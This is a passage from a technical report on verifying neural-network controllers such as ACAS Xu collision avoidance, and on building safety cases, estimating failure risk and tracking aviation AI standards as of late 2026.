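Property 3 is meant to prevent the system from staying silent before a head-on collision. If $s_a$ is the score of advisory $a$, the network must satisfy

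$$\min(s_{\text{weak left}},\, s_{\text{weak right}},\, s_{\text{strong left}},\, s_{\text{strong right}}) < s_{\text{clear}}$$

for every input in the first column. Property 5 is meant to prevent a turn towards a nearby intruder. Property 8 applies when the previous advisory was weak left and there is plenty of time before vertical separation is lost. It prevents a new advisory from needlessly reversing a turn.

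The first two properties cover situations in which a correct output comes too late to prevent the hazard. Under property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time, so if both are at the same height, a near mid-air collision happens whatever the network's output is. Under property 5, the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same height, so a near mid-air collision has already happened. A wrong output in these situations would still reveal a serious fault in the network.

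### Results from Reluplex and later verifiers

Katz and colleagues tested some properties on most of the networks and others on only one, for a total of 171 network-property pairs. Their solver, Reluplex, proved that the property held in 130 pairs, showed that it failed in 36, and timed out on five. The pairs it decided took about ten days of computing in total.

Of the 36 refuted pairs, 35 concerned property 2, under which "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues decided afterwards that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. They may be right, but accepting the behaviour changes the requirement to fit the result, so engineers would need to justify the change from the hazard analysis. The other refuted pair concerned property 8, and its counterexample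 showed a real discrepancy between the network and the table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish, but the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe now allows only 116 seconds per network-property pair. It checks 186 pairs, covering the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that, for these networks, which have only five inputs, splitting the input ranges works better than splitting on ReLU states.

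### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids the intruder. Their assumptions make this easier than it would be for a real system. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft receiving advisories follows each one exactly and immediately.

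Their method works backwards:

1. A program divides all the near-collision states into 1,267,200 small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, the previous advisory and whether their heights are converging.
2. For each set, it calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. It rounds those earlier states to a grid and runs the networks on the rounded values. It keeps only the states in which the networks' output is the advisory that leads to the collision.
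4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active.

If no path leads back to that distance, the system is safe when its inputs are rounded this way. If one does, the program replays the encounter with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If the aircraft then miss each other, the program repeats the search with a finer grid. The method only has to run the networks, so it works for any size or type of network.

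The first search usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. Bak and Tran print four encounters in full:

| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | Heights | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | Same | The aircraft turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but they still collide |
| 114 | 1,100 | Same | The aircraft has cleared the intruder's path and turns back into it |
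| 964 | 1,198 | Converging for 75 seconds | The aircraft keeps turning right until the two meet |
| 111 | 390 | Same | The advisory switches from weak left to strong right seconds before the collision |

The second encounter is the most worrying because the system causes the collision. Given their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned, but they came within 254 feet of each other.

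The fourth may result from how the networks represent the intruder's direction. When the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, this input jumps from $-180$ to $180$ degrees, even though the physical situation has hardly changed.

The third is the least certain, because the aircraft end up 498.5 feet apart, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. Bak and Tran also assign one group of networks to a time of 50 seconds before loss of vertical separation, while Katz and colleagues give 40 seconds for the same group. This value affects when the system switches networks, so the discrepancy could change the outcome.

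Random testing would have revealed some of these failures. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same height, typically with a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. But 150 million such simulations produced no near collisions in which the aircraft's own speed was above 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounded inputs has no near collisions within a limited range of aircraft speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, and it checks the distance only once per second. At a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second, an intruder can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so a near collision could occur between two checks. Bak and Tran note that the analysis could be extended to continuous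 time.

### Why the properties did not exclude these encounters

The simplest reason is that the properties cover other situations. The first three encounters never enter the input set of any of the ten properties. In the second encounter, for example, the aircraft flies at 114 feet per second, while property 3 applies only at speeds of at least 980 feet per second.

Adding more properties of the same kind would not necessarily help. In the second encounter, the system starts with a weak right turn, which is harmless on its own and changes the heading by 1.5 degrees in a second. The collision results from more than 50 further advisories, which come from two other networks because the system switches networks when the previous advisory changes. To write a property that forbids the first turn, engineers would have to know what the networks will do for the next minute, which requires a closed-loop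 analysis.

Katz and colleagues recognised this in 2017. They suggested combining their proofs with an earlier analysis by Jeannin and others, which identified regions where an ACAS X controller is safe.

### The vertical system

In 2024, Teuber and colleagues applied their method VerSAILLE to VCAS, a simplified research version of the system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They used a control envelope for vertical avoidance that Jeannin's group had already proved safe.

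The analysis covered intruders in level flight, at heights up to 8,000 feet apart and 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near collision. The networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", but unsafe after each of the six stronger advisories to climb or descend. Each case took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours to analyse, and each unsafe case had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with counterexamples. In one example, the aircraft has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, but the network then advises it to descend, and an avoidable near collision follows six seconds later.

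The two positive results are narrow. They exclude "clear of conflict" outputs, and a less thorough search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples in both cases. The negative results also need careful interpretation, because an aircraft in service might never reach some of the unsafe states.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion about similar networks. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, they proved that simplified horizontal and vertical systems were safe as long as the aircraft's motion stayed within set bounds. When they relaxed the bounds, unsafe encounters became possible. According to Bak and Tran, the horizontal proof fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran ran their own method on the ACAS Xu prototype at those speeds and found that it was also safe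 with rounded inputs. The two studies therefore agree at those speeds, and the collisions appear when the speeds vary.

### The prototype and the standard

These collisions are not evidence about the standardised ACAS Xu. The standard dates from December 2020, and Boniol and colleagues describe its operational logic as lookup tables, with networks only as a proposed replacement. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) shows that some research versions are much simpler. HCAS, the horizontal counterpart of VCAS, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, whereas the standard covers 0 to 600 knots (about 1,000 feet per second). HCAS covers distances up to 56,000 feet, but the standard requires surveillance of head-on intruders out to about 85,000 feet. Each HCAS network covers 53,792 states, while a comparable part of the full system would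 have about 1.2 billion.

The tables may also be faulty. Teuber and colleagues note that Jeannin's group showed that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. It is unclear from Bak and Tran's encounters whether the networks introduced the faults or the faults were already in their table.

### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

In 2021 Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that uses a network only where a verifier has proved that it agrees with the table. Christensen and colleagues describe how it works. Engineers divide the inputs into boxes along the table's grid, and a verifier checks whether every advisory that the network can give in a box is consistent with the table. If $B$ is the set of boxes without a proof, $T$ the table and $N$ the network, the hybrid gives

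$$H(x) = \begin{cases} T(x) & \text{if } x \in B \\ N(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A poor network makes $B$ larger, so the hybrid needs more memory, but the hybrid is still no less safe than the table. Damour and colleagues tried the method on 304,000 boxes, with both speeds fixed and the aircraft at the same height. The network and the table agreed in about 95 per cent of cases.

Christensen and colleagues built a simpler version for HCAS and VCAS. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong:

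| System | Networks | Grid points per network | Networks correct | Size of networks | Size of stored corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 3.2 MB | 1.5 MB |
| VCAS | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 1.4 MB | 221.4 MB |

Both would fit on a current flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory. For VCAS, the networks are wrong at only about one point in 45, but the corrections take up more than 99 per cent of the space. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 megabytes.

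Their guarantee covers only the grid points, so it is weaker than Damour's between them. In flight, the system therefore rounds each state to the nearest grid point. Christensen and colleagues say that the original tables instead interpolate between points, which can lead to a different advisory.

The decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues may make the networks unnecessary. They reproduce the advisory at every grid point of the full horizontal tables and take up about 12 megabytes in total, compared with 944 for each of the five tables. However, they store only the best advisory, not the scores that ACAS Xu needs when avoiding several intruders at once.

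An exact copy also reproduces any faults in the table. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on their diagrams and report that properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 fail for at least one previous advisory. They see this as a conflict with the results for the networks, but properties 5 and 7 fail only for previous advisories to which Katz and colleagues did not apply them. Properties 1 and 2 are conditions on the scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so Boniol and colleagues cannot have tested them in their original form. If a property does fail on the table, engineers have to decide whether the property or the table is wrong, and a proof that the network agrees with the table cannot settle that.

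## Using the proofs in a safety case

A proof that a network agrees with its lookup table is valuable only if there is good reason to trust the table. In a safety case, engineers have to state that reason and every other assumption the proof depends on, and give evidence for each.

### One argument from claim to evidence

Engineers often lay out a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. They start with a top goal, such as the claim that a system is acceptably safe, and use a stated strategy to break it into smaller goals until they can support each one with evidence. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies the notation to a network, with one goal for its reliability and another for properties such as robustness.

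The car in a crosswind can serve as an example. Suppose that a camera with its own network now measures the car's position, and that the top claim is that the steering will not take the car off a straight road. The closed-loop proof reduces this claim to limits on the steering network, the camera and the wind. The full argument has seven links:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list for the steering is complete | Hazard analysis and review | Judged |
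| The car stays on the road if the steering network, the camera and the wind keep within their limits | Theorem prover | Proved |
| The steering network deviates from its ideal output by less than 1.25 | Verifier | Proved |
| The camera's position estimate is wrong by at most 0.25 | Test images | Measured |
| The wind changes by at most 1 per step | Weather records | Measured |
| The equations describe how the car moves | Test drives and engineers' review | Judged |
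| The car's computer reproduces the verified network closely enough | Comparison runs | Measured |

Engineers can add up the risks from the measured links. Suppose the probability of exceeding its limit is at most $10^{-6}$ per hour for the camera and at most $10^{-7}$ per hour for the wind. The probability that at least one exceeds its limit is then at most $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, even if the two tend to happen together, as they might in a storm. The camera accounts for about 90 per cent of this total.

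A stricter proof about the steering network could allow the camera to be less accurate, though it would not reduce the total directly. If the network deviated by less than 1 instead of 1.25, the car would stay on the road with camera errors of up to a third of a unit. Engineers would then have to verify the network for a slightly wider range of readings.

### Estimating risk cell by cell

For the measured links, engineers need to estimate how often a component fails. Zhao and colleagues use the probability of failure on a random demand, which is an occasion when the system has to respond. If $f_N(x)$ is the network's answer to input $x$ and $f(x)$ the right answer, this probability is

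$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[f_N(x) \ne f(x)]\; O_p(x)$$

The first factor is 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right. The second, the operational profile, is the probability that $x$ comes up in service. For a safety case, engineers would count only the wrong answers that are hazardous.

Nobody can go through all the inputs one by one, but engineers can group them into cells. If a share $w_i$ of demands falls in cell $i$, and the network fails on such a demand with probability $\lambda_i$, the total is

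$$R = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i$$

Suppose a network decides whether a car may change lanes when another vehicle is nearby. The hazardous output is to move into an occupied lane. Engineers have a proof for one cell and failure-free tests for the other two:

| Cell | Share of demands | Evidence | Highest failure probability | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 metres per second, sensors working | 0.95 | Proof | 0 | 0 |
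| Other speeds, sensors working | 0.0499 | 3 million tests | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| A side sensor has failed | 0.0001 | 30 tests | 0.095 | $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The limits for the two tested cells each have 95 per cent confidence. The third cell contains only one demand in 10,000 but contributes more than 99 per cent of the total. The network may rarely fail there, but thirty tests are too few to rule out frequent failures.

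If the car meets ten such demands per hour, the total corresponds to almost $10^{-4}$ dangerous failures per hour, nearly ten times the IET's most lenient limit for functions in continuous use. Doubling the tests in the second cell would lower the total by about 0.25%. Running 3,000 tests in the third cell without a failure would lower it by a factor of more than 60.

Engineers could instead block lane changes whenever a monitor detects a failed sensor. If the monitor misses one failure in 100, the third cell shrinks to one demand in a million. The 30 tests may not represent the cases the monitor misses, so a cautious engineer would assume that the network fails in all of those cases. The cell's contribution would still fall to $10^{-6}$.

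The safety case also needs evidence for the shares. If sensors fail ten times as often in winter, the third contribution grows tenfold even though the network has not changed.

### From a system target to confidence in the network

Engineers have to compare this risk with a target derived from the whole system. Pai's analysis of the sign-warning system gives a full derivation, which starts with a safety assessment and ends with a limit of 0.1 on the probability of missing a sign in one image.

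The derivation is harder if a system has two channels and fails only when both do. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the system fails on one in a million. But Zhao and colleagues point out that a difficult demand is likely to make both channels fail. Suppose that each channel fails only on difficult demands, which are 1 per cent of the total, and that it fails on a tenth of these, independently of the other channel. Each channel still fails on one demand in 1,000, but the system now fails on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Zhao and colleagues regard the general problem of setting targets for such channels as unsolved.

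Engineers combine verification with testing to show that a network meets its target. A verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same in a neighbourhood around each of many sample inputs. If the network answers the samples correctly and the neighbourhoods cover all but a share $\varepsilon$ of demands, the network fails on at most that share. This bound could be wrong if the verifier has a bug or if two inputs in one neighbourhood have different correct answers, so engineers assign it a confidence $\theta$ below 1.

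Tests can then raise the confidence through conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable case that fits the earlier evidence. Let $p$ be the target, with $\varepsilon$ below it. In the least favourable case, the failure probability is $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$ and otherwise just above $p$. After $n$ tests without a failure, the confidence that the network meets its target is

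$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For $\theta = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $p = 10^{-3}$, 3,000 tests raise the confidence from 90 to 99.3 per cent. If $\varepsilon = p$, the confidence stays at $\theta$ however many tests are run.

The result also depends on $\theta$, which is partly a matter of judgement. If reviewers set it at 0.5, the same tests give only 93.7 per cent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose it. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that neither the network nor its conditions of use change.

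This method suits networks with few inputs. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with inputs on a line, where neighbourhoods can cover most of the space. For a small colour image with 3,072 brightness values, a neighbourhood that lets each value change by one level out of 256 covers less than $10^{-5900}$ of all possible images. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space, but a new photograph would still almost never fall inside the neighbourhood of an old one.

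### What standards and regulators require

For conventional aircraft software, white-box evidence includes structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that a single test can achieve full coverage of a neural network, so the measure is of little use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has instead built its guidance around learning assurance, meaning planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process. EASA also expects developers to be able to explain a model's behaviour, and Bezzecchi and colleagues mention rule extraction as one technique for this. They say EASA is still exploring formal methods as a way to show compliance.

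According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not at first accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. These levels normally apply to catastrophic and hazardous failures, which include two of the four failures of the Smart Eye landing aid. Dividing the system may help if a conventional component can prevent the worst failures by itself, because analysts might then be able to assign the network a lower level. Making the network a small part of a larger system is not enough to avoid the restriction.

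Industry and regulators are also writing a joint aviation standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The 2025 draft (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*) covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, up to level C. Its basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Engineers assess each constituent as a whole, so the standard divides the system but does not require them to divide the network.

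Outside aviation, the main general document is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged. The report lists the "non-separability of particular system behaviour" among the problems of verification. The measures it covers include a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits. The certification company Nemko notes that the report offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body.

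ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers AI safety in road vehicles, from deriving requirements to providing evidence for the final argument. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes it in an overview of current standards.

Other ISO/IEC documents deal directly with proof. ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 explains how to assess a network's robustness with formal methods, and ISO/IEC cite it in a draft of the next part. TS 42119-3, also a draft, treats formal methods, simulation and evaluation as a complement to testing, not a replacement.

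Few of these documents are binding. The EU's AI Act is law, and the UN's new driving rules bind the countries that apply them, but neither requires a formal proof about a network. EASA (2026) published its first proposed AI rules for aviation in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to respond to the public comments, and that a second proposal would apply the rules to individual areas of aviation. ED-324 was planned for June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development that month, and the working group's EUROCAE page gives a target of 31 December.

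| Document | Latest known status, early December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with obligations applying in stages | Binding |
| EASA's proposed AI rules (NPA 2025-07) | Comments closed in March 2026 | Proposal |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 | Draft guidance |
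| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | None yet |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft, comments on Part 3 closed in April 2026 | None yet |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

In the meantime, regulators set conditions for individual projects. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small network complies with existing rules. The network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, so it has the same kind of advisory role Kurd and Kelly described in 2003.

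### Evidence about the process and about the product

Process evidence shows that developers followed prescribed steps, such as checking the training data, while product evidence shows that the finished network has a certain property. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes process over evaluating the deployed model. The FAA expects developers to set requirements for characteristics such as the model's expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

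Some of the highway networks that Cheng and colleagues verified violated the safety property even though their training data contained no dangerous moves, which supports the FAA's view. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a similar industry view that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses.

The defenders of process evidence reply that a systematic approach limits development errors and unintended behaviour. Some errors also cannot be detected by examining the finished product. Suppose developers train 100 networks that each misclassify 2 per cent of images, and test them all on the same 1,000 images. A typical network makes 20 mistakes, but the luckiest may make only about ten. If the developers choose that network and report its score, its error rate appears to be about half its true value, and nobody could discover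 this from its weights. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from a project between EASA and the company Daedalean, therefore calls for careful control when developers evaluate several models on one test set.

For a property that a verifier can check, a proof is better evidence than any record of how developers trained the network. Process evidence matters most for the links in the safety argument that rest on measurement or judgement, such as whether the camera's test images were independent of its training images. It also helps guard against errors in the proof. Routine document control, for example, should catch mistakes like the one in the antibiotic device, where the printed command and the generated file had two drug rates the wrong way round.

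### Proofs after retraining

Retraining a network normally invalidates a verifier's proof about it. Earlier test results also count for less, because they came from a different network. The hazard analysis, the requirements and the closed-loop proof for the crosswind car would remain valid.

If a proof leaves a margin, it may survive a small change. In the three-neuron steering network, the highest command in the required range is $-0.59$ degrees. The three units can reach at most 1.35, 0.9 and 1.15, which add up to 3.4. If retraining changes each of the three output weights by at most 0.17 and leaves the rest of the network alone, the command can rise by at most

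$$0.17 \times (1.35 + 0.9 + 1.15) = 0.578$$

The command therefore stays below $-0.01$ and still points left, so engineers do not need to run the verifier again.

Decomposition can also reduce how much engineers have to prove again after retraining. If they cut a network between layers and retrain only the late part, the proof about the early part still holds. If they retrain only the early part, they have to prove again that its outputs stay within the agreed set, but they can keep the proof about the late part.

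A network that learns in service is harder to accommodate because it may change before anyone can check it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines verification as the function moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. DNV (2026), an assurance company, likewise considers a one-time assessment insufficient for AI systems. The FAA will initially approve only models that no longer learn. Engineers could let a copy of the network learn and install that copy only after a verifier has checked it.

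They could also prove a property for every set of weights that learning can reach, which is the idea behind the bounds in SCANN. For the three-neuron network, the calculation above covers any learning that keeps each output weight within 0.17 of its verified value. This limit has to apply to the total change since the proof, because if it applied only to each update, a series of small updates could move the weights far outside the proved range.

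Engineers may have to repeat some of the work even if they don't retrain the network. They often compress a network before installing it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. Cima and colleagues stress that guarantees established on the development computer must still hold on the aircraft. Rounding the three output weights to the nearest quarter would change each by at most 0.125, which the margin covers. New hardware can also round calculations differently. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's guidance any change of platform requires an analysis of which assurance objectives engineers must reassess.
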